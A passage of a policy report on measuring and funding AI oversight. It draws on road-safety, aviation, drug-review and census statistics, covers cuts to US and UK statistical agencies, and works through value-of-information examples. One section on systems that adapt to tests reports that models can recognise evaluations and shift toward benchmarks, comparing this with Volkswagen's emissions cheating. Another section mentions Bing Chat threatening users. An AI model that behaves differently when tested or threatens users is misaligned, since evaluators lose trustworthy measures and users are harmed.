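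Kuznets had to decide what counted as income. He left out unpaid housework and warned against treating national income as a measure of welfare. Government statisticians are still working on how to count housework. *2026 Midyear Update*, a review of the federal statistical agencies for the American Statistical Association (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), mentions that they recently expanded their estimates of the value of household production. The Senate did not wait for economists to agree on a definition of income, and they might still not agree on one.

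### Road deaths, near misses and crash tests

For decades, the main yearly totals of American road deaths came from the National Safety Council, a private body founded by employers. They showed that tens of thousands of people died each year, but little about which cars or roads were most dangerous. In the mid-1960s, public criticism of car makers, most famously by Ralph Nader, helped persuade Congress to create a federal road-safety regulator. In 1975 this regulator, by then called NHTSA, began a census of fatal crashes. It pays the states to put police reports and other records into a standard form. The Federal Highway Administration separately uses the states' traffic counts to estimate the distance driven.

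About 44,500 people died on American roads in 1975 and about 40,900 in 2023, a fall of 8 percent. But Americans drove nearly two and a half times as far in 2023, so deaths per 100 million miles fell 62 percent, from about 3.35 to 1.26. Anyone who had only the death counts would miss most of this improvement. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has some interest in reporting good results, since it also writes the safety rules. But other people can check road deaths against death certificates and police reports, and most harms from AI don't leave records like these.

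Aviation investigators knew about crashes but not about near misses. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood their instructions on the way into Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences.

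NASA therefore took over the reports in 1976. The FAA still funds the system, but NASA's analysts remove names before passing reports on. The FAA also waives penalties for most accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. Like the voluntary reports that Gailmard and colleagues propose for AI, the system is good at finding hazards but can't produce an incident rate.

Crash tests for car buyers began without a disaster or a new tax. The federal government started rating new cars in head-on crashes in the late 1970s. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, added a test in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. The institute buys most of its test cars from dealers, so manufacturers can't send it specially prepared ones.

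Insurers pay for these tests because they also pay for injuries. Suppose a test costs $1 million and leads to design changes that cut claims by $20 million. An insurer with a tenth of the market saves $2 million, so it would gain even if it paid for the whole test. Insurers could pay for similar tests of AI, but only if they sell enough cover for AI harms to make safer systems worth paying for.

The owners of dangerous equipment have sometimes paid for inspections themselves. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. An inspector could have found the defect in time, but few owners had their boilers checked regularly. More than 20 businessmen then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first of the German testing organisations known as TÜV. Owners paid the association instead of each hiring an inspector,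 which made it harder for any one of them to buy a good result. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) use this history in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* to argue for setting up similar bodies before an AI disaster. They contrast the association with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud in Enron's accounts.

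Drug companies pay for the evidence about their products and for much of the work of checking it. In the early twentieth century, the American Medical Association ran a voluntary review of medicines. A poisonous liquid antibiotic killed about 100 people in 1937, and Congress then required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs were safe. After the thalidomide disaster, a 1962 law also required them to show that the drugs worked. Taxpayers funded the reviews, and by the 1980s they were so slow that drug companies and people with AIDS were protesting. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviews in return for meeting deadlines.

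The FDA's fee for a major drug application is now more than $4 million. The company can't choose its reviewer, and it owes the money whether or not the FDA approves the drug. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry first, so the companies have some influence over how quickly reviewers work. Companies pay because they can't sell a new drug without approval, a requirement that most AI products don't face.

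### Safeguards for official figures

Official figures can be better than private ones partly because governments can make people answer. In 2006, when the law required Canadian households to answer the long census form, about 94 percent did so. In 2011 the government made the form voluntary and sent it to more households, and the response rate fell to 69 percent. The next government restored the requirement for 2016, and the rate rose to 98 percent.

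The Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey is voluntary, so the Bureau has to contact 200,000 businesses to get about 32,000 answers on AI use. If a legal requirement raised the response rate from 16 to 90 percent, the Bureau could get as many answers by contacting only about 36,000. Businesses as a whole would spend no more time on the survey, and nonresponse would distort the results far less. Some owners would resent having to answer, though far fewer would be contacted.

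Because the law keeps businesses' answers confidential, agencies also have to prevent readers from using a published table to work out one company's figure. Agencies can merge categories, leave cells blank or add small random errors, called noise. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise. Noise makes figures for small places less accurate, so there is a case for limiting it. But if only two AI providers serve an industry in one state, an agency that can't add noise may have to leave the state out or merge it with others. Pierson and colleagues think the order also conflicts with federal rules that let statistical agencies choose their own methods.

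Fixed release dates stop politicians from holding back bad news. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) normally publishes its jobs report on the first Friday of the month, under a federal rule that gives agencies at most 22 working days to release major economic figures. The head of BLS plays no part in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before publication, according to the American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Official Statistics*. By contrast, an AI company can choose when, or whether, to publish a study of its users.

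NASA's role in aviation separates the analysts from the organisation that pays them. Statistical agencies can't separate the two as fully, because the government that funds them also wants good economic news. They rely on career staff and on rules that forbid their parent departments to interfere with methods. These protections are weaker than they appear if a president can dismiss the agency's head.

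Agencies also take great care to keep long-running statistics comparable over time. BLS and the Census Bureau spent eight years preparing the 1994 redesign of the household survey. They tested the changes on more than 100,000 people and ran the new survey alongside the old one for 18 months, so users could distinguish changes in the economy from changes caused by the new questionnaire. The Census Bureau did nothing comparable when it reworded its question about AI use, or when it had to rename AI "Super Intelligence".

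### What AI does not share with cars and jobs

An 18-month parallel survey worked for unemployment because what it meant to have a job changed little over that time. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, AI time horizons would grow 32-fold over the same period. Statistical agencies are therefore badly suited to measuring what the best models can do, but they are better suited to measuring adoption, which changes slowly enough to track with monthly or even quarterly surveys.

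Miles and deaths were also fairly easy to define. Officials could settle borderline cases with a rule, as NHTSA's census does by counting only deaths within 30 days of a crash. An AI "use" has no natural unit, as the three denominators for hospitals showed. Unemployment is the more encouraging precedent, because statisticians turned a vague idea into a workable question about what people did in one week.

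The number of firms matters too. Thousands of employers contribute to the jobs figures, so a published total reveals little about any one of them. The German boiler owners had similar equipment and a common interest in preventing explosions. Only a handful of companies supply the leading AI models, so a published total may reveal a company's secrets to its rivals, and one company's refusal to take part can make the total useless. The businesses that use AI are much more like ordinary survey respondents, because there are many hospitals, banks and law firms of each size.

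### US agencies with fewer staff and fewer answers

American statistical agencies would have to take on AI measurement while much weaker than they were a few years ago. All 13 main agencies have lost staff since January 2025, according to Pierson and colleagues, and six have lost at least a third. The table shows seven that could answer questions about AI.

| Agency | What it could measure about AI | Staff, 2024 to 2026 | Budget after inflation, 2009 to 2026 |
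|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Effects on jobs and pay | −20.5% | −20.5% |
| Census Bureau | Use by businesses | −19.3% | −8.7% (regular surveys only) |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | Contribution to national output | −20.9% | −15.0% |
| National Center for Health Statistics | Use in health care | −18.4% | −18.7% |
| Energy Information Administration | Data centres' electricity use | −33.7% | −18.5% |
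| Bureau of Transportation Statistics | Use in transport | −36.0% | −33.0% |
| National Center for Education Statistics | Use in schools | −88.0% | −10.2% |

Agencies cannot always spend all the money Congress gives them. Congress gave the education agency $315 million for 2025, but the Education Department and the White House budget office agreed to spend only $154 million. The agency's staff fell from about 100 to 12.

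Statistical agencies' budgets were shrinking under presidents from both parties before the latest cuts. The theory of public goods offers a simple explanation, that many people benefit a little from good statistics and few of them lobby for the money. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* that the latest cuts could hide the effects of reductions in food aid and health coverage. That may be one result, but it can't explain the earlier declines.

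In 2025 BLS stopped collecting consumer prices in three cities and dropped about 350 producer price indexes, according to Axios' *Trump cuts threaten jobs, inflation data collection* (2025). The Bureau of Economic Analysis ended its Digital Economy Satellite Account, which would have been a natural place to start measuring AI's contribution to output. An agency can still take on a narrow new task if its leaders make it a priority. The Energy Information Administration, for example, has been running pilot surveys of data centres covering ten states despite losing a third of its staff.

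Fewer people answer the surveys, too. The response rate for the household survey fell from 87 percent in 2015 to 69 percent in 2025, and the rate for the survey of employers, which produces the monthly jobs count, fell from 62 to 42 percent, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. In November 2025 the household rate dropped to 64 percent, the lowest on record. According to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*, people worry about privacy and the time involved, and interviewers find it harder to reach them.

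This has made the unemployment rate less precise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), a report to Congress, reports a sample of 60,000 households, the same as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61 percent. Twenty years ago, one month's data could reliably detect a change of 0.18 percentage points in the unemployment rate, but detecting a change that small now takes two months of data. In 2025 BLS relaxed its standard for the monthly change the survey must be able to detect from 0.2 points to 0.3.

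Low response rates can also bias the results, but GAO reviewed several studies, none covering the years after 2021, and found little sign of this in the unemployment rate. BLS still considers its estimates reliable, and all 14 experts GAO interviewed agreed that the jobs report met users' needs. The evidence gives more reason to worry about future figures than to think today's headline figures are wrong.

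BLS and the Census Bureau hope to get more responses by letting households answer online. People may answer differently online than they would to an interviewer, so the agencies want to test the new version on 45,000 extra households a month for about 18 months. They estimate the whole plan would cost $60 million a year, or roughly 8 or 9 percent of BLS's budget. If Congress doesn't pay for the test, BLS can either delay the change or risk a jump in measured unemployment that it can't explain.

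### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a jobs report with weak growth and large downward revisions to the previous two months. Hours later, President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters that Trump accused her of manipulating the figures but gave no evidence, and that none had emerged since.

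Revisions are a normal result of publishing quickly. In 2024 BLS had replies from only about 60 percent of the survey's employers when it published each first estimate, and about 90 percent two months later. It then corrects the figures each year against unemployment-insurance records, which cover 97 percent of jobs. In an example from GAO, BLS first estimated that employers added 187,000 jobs in July 2023, then revised this to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally 148,000. If BLS had published only the final figure, it would have looked more accurate, but users would have waited a year and a half for an estimate.

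The dismissal did not give the White House control of the numbers, and BLS continued to report bad news, including job losses in some months. But an official who expects to lose her job over a weak figure has a reason to delay it or explain it away, even if she can't change it. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the agency, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked at BLS since 2015, by 51 votes to 47. That day, BLS published its largest downward revisions since the ones that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

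Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change in methods and that BLS would announce it in advance. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, welcomed the appointment but worries about a new category of federal employees who are easier to dismiss. The June 2026 order on this category covers some statisticians in the White House budget office, but Pierson and colleagues found only one post in a statistical agency that it names directly. When asked about politicisation, Mark Calabria, the government's chief statistician, replied that "everything in government is embedded in politics and is embedded in accountability", according to Nextgov's *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its ‘basic mission’* (2025).

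Agencies should be accountable for their methods but not punished for their results. This would matter for AI, because an administration that has promised an AI boom would not welcome figures showing large job losses.

### The October that nobody surveyed

A 43-day government shutdown prevented the Census Bureau from conducting the household survey in October 2025. BLS therefore has no unemployment rate for that month, the first such gap in the survey's history. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta also had to temporarily stop publishing its measure of wage growth (Miller and Pitts, 2026, *More than Missing Data*).

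After the government reopened, BLS could not recover the missing October survey answers, even with more money. Interviewers ask what people did in one particular week, and few people could remember in December whether they had looked for work in the second week of October. BLS could still collect October job counts because employers keep payroll records. AI usage records from 2026 will likewise still exist in 2028 if companies keep them, but few workers will remember in 2028 which tasks they did without AI in 2026.

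During the shutdown, the FDA could keep reviewing drug applications with fees that companies had already paid. A survey that depends on money Congress approves each year has no such reserve. For a measurement whose value depends on being collected without gaps, a reserve that can cover several months of fieldwork may be worth more than a slightly larger annual budget.

### Britain's labour force survey

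Britain has fared worse. The response rate for the Labour Force Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, fell to 17.4 percent in 2023, according to Civil Service World's *ONS efforts to transform Labour Force Survey hit staff wellbeing*. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) temporarily stopped publishing estimates from the survey. At its lowest, the survey reached only about 14,000 households in Great Britain.

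To work out what went wrong, ONS researchers have since linked people's survey answers to payroll tax records and adjusted the survey to match (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026, *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*). In early 2024 the adjusted employment rate was 0.8 percentage points higher than the published one, a difference of roughly a third of a million people. The adjustment lowered the rate during the peak of the pandemic and made little difference in 2025. Because the error changed direction, it distorted the trend as well as the level, and Britain probably had a stronger recovery in employment than the official figures showed. ONS considers the work early research and has not revised the official series.

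Fixing the survey has created a new problem. If a survey misses 300,000 employees one year because they don't reply, and reaches them the next, employment will appear to grow by 300,000 even if nobody has found a job. In October 2026 the survey showed a rise of 314,000 employees over the year, but payroll records showed a fall of 92,000. ONS thought improvements to the survey had probably raised its growth figure, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026). A month later, official unemployment fell to 4.6 percent while the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits rose. The MP Chris Curtis complained in *We don’t know how many people are unemployed* (2026) that ministers get blame or credit for changes that may not have happened.

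ONS has been developing an online-first replacement and running it alongside the old survey. An assessment in July 2026 found that the replacement was not ready. ONS will decide in July 2027 whether to switch that November, according to Allwork.Space's *U.K. Delays Labor Market Survey Overhaul to 2027* (2026). The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026), which oversees ONS, reports that running both surveys continues to strain ONS's resources.

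Money is only part of the explanation. ONS's funding has been roughly flat after inflation since 2020, but the Tony Blair Institute's *Better Statistics, Better Government* (2026) also cites reviews that found poor management and a failure to set priorities. With those problems, a larger grant might not have improved the survey.

### Giving these agencies AI duties

The Tony Blair Institute proposes that ONS run a permanent tracker of AI's adoption and its effects on firms, workers and public services. It argues that ONS will be unprepared for faster economic change if it only repairs old surveys. BLS also sees AI as a subject for the household survey, but as part of a larger redesign after the online version is working. It plans to include the online version in the official figures only in the third year after the test begins.

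Adding AI questions to the household survey sooner would cost little, but the sample is too small to measure many of the things people care about. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people. If 350,000 Americans work as young software developers, the survey reaches about 100 of them, and an estimate of the share who use AI could easily be wrong by ten percentage points. The extra questions would also lengthen an interview that people are increasingly unwilling to do.

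Administrative records seem more promising. Payroll data revealed the errors in Britain's survey, and the US uses unemployment-insurance records to correct its job counts every year. An agency could do the same for AI by publishing quick estimates from a business survey and later correcting them with AI companies' billing records. It would need the power to obtain those records. The ONS can legally demand data from companies, but the Tony Blair Institute found that in practice it mostly buys data or negotiates each agreement separately.

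Someone would also have to define AI use and keep the definition stable. Outside experts used to advise BLS on questions like this, but the Commerce and Labor Departments abolished three advisory committees in 2025, and GAO found that BLS had no plan to replace the advice. *Building the National Data Ecosystem America Deserves*, by USAFacts and the Center for Open Data Enterprise, counts over 100 federal bodies that produce data besides the 13 main agencies, with nobody accountable for all of them. Without a lead agency, the Census Bureau, BLS and the health and education agencies could each adopt a different definition.

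The agencies' own use of AI may free some staff. *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI* (Gerard, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau uses language models to sort people's descriptions of their jobs into standard categories, which saves its clerks from handling about 500,000 cases a year. But faster processing does not get more people to answer surveys. Researchers are also exploring whether models could simulate survey respondents, which might help test questions but can't show how many firms started using AI last month.

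In *America's Workforce Desperately Needs a Data Overhaul*, the economist Julia Lane argues that federal agencies are too slow at hiring, buying computers and getting approvals. She proposes starting with an independent centre outside government, which would first analyse job advertisements and CVs. Such a centre could start sooner and would be harder for a president to control. But it couldn't compel anyone to answer, and job advertisements show what employers want rather than how their staff use AI. If the centre depended on donors, its data series could end when their interests changed.

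The history of national income statistics suggests a way to combine the two approaches. A private group developed the methods, and the government took over once it needed the figures regularly. Similarly, a nonprofit could test definitions of AI use for two or three years while the agencies repair their main surveys. An agency would then take over with a separate budget that includes enough to run the old and new versions together for a year. Without that extra money, the agency would have to split its interviewers' time between new AI questions and measuring unemployment.

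## What studies say measurement is worth

An agency choosing between new AI questions and better unemployment figures would want to know what each is worth. This is hard to work out because statistics are free to use and so have no price. When ONS valued the 2011 census of England and Wales, it got around this problem in three main ways.

The first method is to ask what users would spend if the statistic didn't exist. If a council would have commissioned its own survey for £100,000, the census saves it £100,000. ONS thinks such figures are too low, because a council would probably expect at least £200,000 of benefits before it spent that much. But they can also be too high, since some councils would go without a survey rather than pay for one.

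Another way to value data is to find out what users would pay for it. Some of the people ONS asked suspected it was planning to charge them, and companies didn't want to reveal how they used the data. So to value the data's use in research, ONS looked at what funders had spent on studies that used only census data, and assumed the results were worth at least that much to the funders.

The third is to estimate how much a statistic improves people's decisions. This is the most direct measure of its value, but the hardest to get right.

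### When data changes a decision

Economists calculate the value of information as follows:

value of information = expected value of the best choice with the data − expected value of the best choice without it

The expected value is the average of the possible results, with each weighted by its probability.

Suppose a ministry decides a million benefit claims a year, and each wrong decision costs $50. An AI system that costs the same to run as the ministry's staff gets 6 percent of claims wrong. Nobody has measured the staff's error rate, but officials think that 4 percent and 10 percent are equally likely. If it is 10 percent, switching to AI would prevent 40,000 errors and save $2 million a year. If it is 4 percent, switching would cause 20,000 extra errors and cost $1 million a year.

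Without a human baseline, the ministry should switch, because an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million is an expected gain of $500,000. With a perfectly accurate baseline, it would switch only if the staff's rate was 10 percent. Its expected gain would rise to $1 million, because it would have an even chance of gaining $2 million and no risk of a loss. The baseline is worth the difference, $500,000 a year.

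Now suppose the AI system gets only 3 percent of claims wrong. Switching would save $3.5 million or $500,000, depending on the staff's error rate, so the ministry should switch either way. Officials are just as uncertain about their staff as before, but measuring the staff's error rate is worth nothing because the result can't change the decision. It would also be worth nothing if the law required a person to decide every claim.

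The value of a trial also depends on its accuracy. In the example of the AI system with the 6 percent error rate, suppose the trial of the staff has a 20 percent chance of indicating the wrong rate. If it indicates 10 percent, switching has an expected gain of $1.4 million. If it indicates 4 percent, the ministry should keep its staff. The two results are equally likely, so the expected gain is $700,000, and the trial is worth only $200,000. A trial that was right two-thirds of the time would be worth nothing, because even if it indicated 4 percent, the ministry would expect to do no better by keeping its staff than by switching.

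If other ministries face similar decisions, the value to each of them counts as well, as in Samuelson's condition for public goods.

### Valuations of three censuses

After the 2001 census, a parliamentary committee complained that ONS could not justify spending more than £250 million on it. ONS later estimated that the 2011 census brought benefits of about £500 million a year, more than half of them to businesses.

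A few assumptions account for much of the total. After discussions with councils, ONS assumed that census data was worth 1 percent of their capital spending on primary schools, housing and transport. That produced £146 million a year, or 29 percent of the benefits. If the true figure is half a percent, the total falls by £73 million. Another £33 million came from assuming that, without the census, interest rates would have a 50 percent chance of being wrong by a quarter of a point for one year in every 25.

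*Valuing the Census* (Bakker 2014) compared New Zealand's census with the next-best source of data for each use. The government was dividing about NZ$11 billion of health funding among 20 districts, partly by population. Without a census, it would probably have relied on enrolments with local health organisations. These covered 78 percent of the estimated population in one district and slightly more than 100 percent in another, so some districts would have received too little money and others too much. Bakker assumed that an extra dollar does more good where money is short, so the losses in underfunded districts would outweigh the gains elsewhere. Bakker estimated that avoiding this misallocation was worth about NZ$15 million a year.

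Bakker had less evidence about the value of other uses of the census. He assumed that without it, between 1 and 5 percent of long-term infrastructure investment would be badly timed or in the wrong place, at a cost of NZ$7 million to NZ$36 million a year. He also assumed that census data made policy advice on Māori development 20 percent more effective. Bakker described his figures as "neither precise nor comprehensive".

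Lateral Economics spoke to more than 45 users and experts for *Valuing the Australian Census* (2019) and valued the census's main uses at A$666 million a year, almost two-thirds of it from better infrastructure planning. It then added 25 percent, chosen "somewhat arbitrarily", for the many small uses it could not value one by one. Without that addition, the return falls from about six dollars per dollar spent to five.

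The table compares these results with the forecast for the 2021 census of England and Wales, as described by ONS (2022).

| Study | Estimated benefit | Costs included | Return per dollar or pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker, New Zealand | NZ$480 million to NZ$1.78 billion over 25 years, after subtracting costs | Running the census and the public's time | 5, after subtracting costs |
| Lateral Economics, Australia | A$832 million a year | Running the census, the public's time and the economic cost of taxes | 6, before subtracting costs |
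| ONS, England and Wales (forecast) | £5.5 billion over ten years | Spending on the census | 5 |

The ratios differ more than they appear to. Bakker subtracted the cost of the census, so his five dollars correspond to about six on the Australian measure. A 2021 update of the New Zealand study lowered the return to four. If Lateral Economics had counted only the Australian government's spending, it would have found a return of about eight.

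The British ratio also depends on which spending counts. According to ONS's *Census 2021 General report for England and Wales*, the census cost £539 million and was part of an £820 million modernisation programme. The forecast benefits are about ten times the cost of the census but less than seven times the cost of the whole programme.

### Other public data

In 2014 the US Commerce Department took another approach and added up the revenue of businesses that rely heavily on government data. The total ranged from $24 billion to $221 billion a year, depending on which businesses it included. The figures show that companies build large businesses on free public data, but revenue is a poor measure of what the data is worth. A company that sells $10 million of market reports may spend $9 million producing them, and might sell almost as many using private data. The department also had no estimate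 of what the same people and money would otherwise have produced, so dividing the revenue by the cost of the statistics wouldn't give a benefit-cost ratio.

The UK Government's *Value of Public Sector Data Estimate* (2025) starts with the cost of producing the data, about £30 billion a year. It multiplies this by estimates of how much more people would use the data if it were free and how much others would benefit from the products made with it. The result is between £15 billion and £200 billion, a wide range because nobody has good estimates of either effect. If a department spends twice as much to collect the same data, this method doubles the data's estimated value, so the method can't identify which data is worth collecting.

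### Why the estimates may be too high

Statistical offices, which need evidence to defend their budgets, commissioned or carried out all three census studies. Stats NZ, for example, cited the five-dollar return in its business case for a later census. This doesn't mean anyone skewed the results. Lateral Economics reports that the Australian Bureau of Statistics insisted on independence, and an outside economist reviewed the work.

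The choice of people to ask is probably a bigger source of bias. For the 2021 forecast, ONS consulted five councils and one representative from each of 11 industries, all drawn from a membership organisation for commercial users of government population data. It then scaled up the representatives' estimates to whole industries. ONS's *Detailed methods for assessing the benefits of Census 2021, England and Wales* (2023) acknowledges that councils that value its data most may be more likely to take part, and that the business representatives may know more than most about how to use a census. ONS planned to ask the remaining councils whether the estimates fitted them. That would help, although councils that are keen users of the data may also be more likely to answer.

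Several other choices could raise the estimates:

- The New Zealand and Australian studies compare the census with existing alternatives, as if nobody would ever build a replacement. Balmford, Tunny and Gruen (2019), in *Comparing the Census to alternative data or information*, rightly argue that a census should get credit only for what it adds to the alternatives. But users told Bakker that they would probably join together to create a substitute, which would shrink the long-run loss.
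- Several statistics can claim credit for the same decision. Population forecasts influenced 98 percent of the infrastructure investment that Bakker considered, but forecasts of GDP influenced half of it and energy forecasts almost half.
- One company's gain may be another's loss. ONS counted £47 million a year from helping retailers choose sites for their shops. If a well-placed supermarket mostly takes customers from a rival, the country gains much less than the supermarket does.

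The studies also leave out benefits they couldn't price, such as fair electoral boundaries and better-informed public debate. ONS believes it significantly underestimated the value to central government. Cook (2024), in *Illuminating the intergenerational value of regular population censuses*, argues that cost-benefit analysis obscures the value of population statistics. With a return of five to one, the census would still be well worth its cost if the benefits were half the estimate. The studies are therefore fairly good evidence that a census is better than no census, but weak evidence for any particular ratio of benefits to costs.

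### Why New Zealand still dropped its census

Even when a census has a high return, a cheaper method may provide most of the same benefits. In June 2025, New Zealand announced that from 2030 it would replace its traditional census with administrative records and a smaller annual survey. The New Zealand Government's *Sharpened Focus On Quality Economic, Population Stats* reports that the cost of the census rose from NZ$104 million in 2013 to NZ$325 million in 2023. Newstalk ZB's *NZ census scrapped as govt moves to monthly inflation figures* reports that the next full census would have cost nearly NZ$400 million and that the government had set aside NZ$227 million for the new approach.

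If those budgets cover comparable work, the question was whether a full census would provide at least NZ$173 million more in benefits than the cheaper system. Bakker had recognised in 2014 that his ratio could not be used to answer that. In the same week that New Zealand scrapped its census, advisers recommended that Britain keep its own in something like its current form (Daily Research News Online's *New Zealand Scraps Census* (2025)), although each country's census had been valued at about five times its cost.

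### Putting a price on an AI baseline

None of these valuations covers an AI baseline, and Esposito and Zhang had no figure for what a harder benchmark question is worth.

Applying the census method to AI would be easy, but the result would rest on a guess about how much the data improves spending. For example, a government that spends $500 million a year on retraining could value figures on AI adoption at $5 million by assuming that they make the spending 1 percent more effective.

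It would be better to start with a particular decision and ask what officials would do without the figure, which results would change their minds, and how likely those results are. Population counts often enter funding formulas automatically, so a more accurate count changes how money is distributed without anyone acting on it. AI statistics are rarely built into decisions this way. If a labour ministry would fund the same retraining whatever an adoption survey found, the survey is worth nothing for that decision.

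A funder can also work backwards from the price. If timing people on a set of long tasks costs $1.2 million, it needs at least a one in ten chance of preventing a $12 million mistake to pay for itself. A company or regulator may find it easier to judge whether that chance is plausible than to put an exact value on the data.

### Waiting for evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can delay the rules that would produce that evidence. Officials who value measurements because they improve decisions may be tempted to put off decisions in this way until they have more data.

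Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to study. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. The researchers add that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

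Their solution is to treat two kinds of rule differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to document risks. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They propose 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. One would require developers to report regularly on the uses and effects of their models after release. Of the seven jurisdictions Casper and colleagues compared in February 2025, only the EU had such a requirement.

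This is a strong objection to using a missing baseline as an excuse for delay, but not to paying for the baseline. In the benefits example, suppose a trial of the staff takes a year. If the ministry waits for the result before switching, it gives up an expected $500,000, as much as a perfect baseline is worth in a year. It could instead switch immediately, have some staff decide a sample of claims, and switch back if the staff prove better than the AI system. This works only if the decision is easy to reverse. A ministry that had dismissed all its experienced staff might not be able to switch back, so it would have more reason to measure first.

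Some of the people Casper and colleagues criticise also support collecting evidence. Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, but they also called for incident reporting and monitoring. Much of the remaining disagreement is over which rules are burdensome enough to need strong evidence first. Casper and colleagues call the burden of unnecessary registration paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks from AI. That is plausible, but it is less obvious for independent risk assessments, which take skilled people much longer than filling in a form. Process rules must also require the right figures, and the main incident-reporting laws still don't require a count of uses.

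### Systems that adapt to the test

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, raises a different problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that once people know how others assess them, they start to aim for the measure instead of what it is supposed to represent, as when schools teach to the test. Gasser and his co-authors argue that the problem is worse with AI, because developers use test results to train models, and models can adapt without anyone planning it. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested.

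Adaptation makes a measurement less accurate and therefore less valuable. Suppose the AI system in the benefits example gets 6 percent of claims wrong on a well-known test but 12 percent wrong in real use. If the staff got 10 percent wrong, the ministry would switch to a system that made more mistakes than they did, even if it had measured the staff's error rate perfectly.

This adaptation mainly affects the AI system's score, not the staff's. Counts of use and harm are also mostly safe from it, because learning to give better answers on a test doesn't change how many hospitals report using a model or how many patients they treat for injuries.

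Companies can still adapt to these counts by choosing convenient definitions of a use or a serious incident, particularly if a bad number leads to a penalty. Monitoring after release can also become less reliable over time, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Counts collected only for statistics, like the Census Bureau's, should remain more reliable, because businesses have little to gain by giving false answers.

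Gasser and his co-authors recommend using several measures at once, having different organisations check them, and retiring tests that nobody has recently shown to be valid. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Researchers helped expose the cheating by measuring exhaust from cars on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to compare test scores with error rates in a random sample of real cases.

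In March 2026, NIST found that monitoring of AI systems after release was underdeveloped and that testing before release received far more money and attention. An extra dollar may therefore do more good if spent on counting use and harm than on another capability test, provided someone will use the results to make a decision.

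## Who pays for AI measurement now

AI companies carry out most of the published tests of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identifies who ran each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and who funded the evaluator. System cards are the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. Developers ran 68 percent of the evaluations, or about 353, themselves. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' cards, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

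The outside evaluators in turn depend on a small set of foundations, companies and governments. The researchers found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. If 40 grants were scattered at random among 20 funders, the average would be two each, but one funder might well make five. One possible explanation for the extra concentration is Olson's theory that the few who care most end up paying.

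The 68 percent is a share of evaluations, not of money. If each of the roughly 166 others cost three times as much as an internal one, outsiders would account for nearly 60 percent of the spending. The 68 percent figure also leaves out tests that no developer cited, such as those outsiders run after a model's release, so it may overstate the companies' share of all testing. The researchers could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose.

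*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly describes the outside evaluators as a small number of specialised private organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, plus a few government agencies. They mostly test what models can do, and only a few developers take part, all voluntarily.

### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest budget of the three main government bodies that publish comparable figures or contracts. The UK's science ministry planned to spend £66 million on it in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years, enough to maintain its current operations (DSIT 2025). If inflation is 2 percent a year, the last £60 million will buy about 6 percent less than the first.

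Some measurements are getting more expensive much faster than that. If AI time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the $1.2 million set of human times would cost $120 million two years later, more than the institute's whole budget of about $80 million.

The institute's budget is also small compared with Britain's other spending on science. DSIT plans to spend £131 million in 2026/27 on the National Measurement System, which maintains standards for quantities such as mass and time. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the four years in which the institute will get £240 million.

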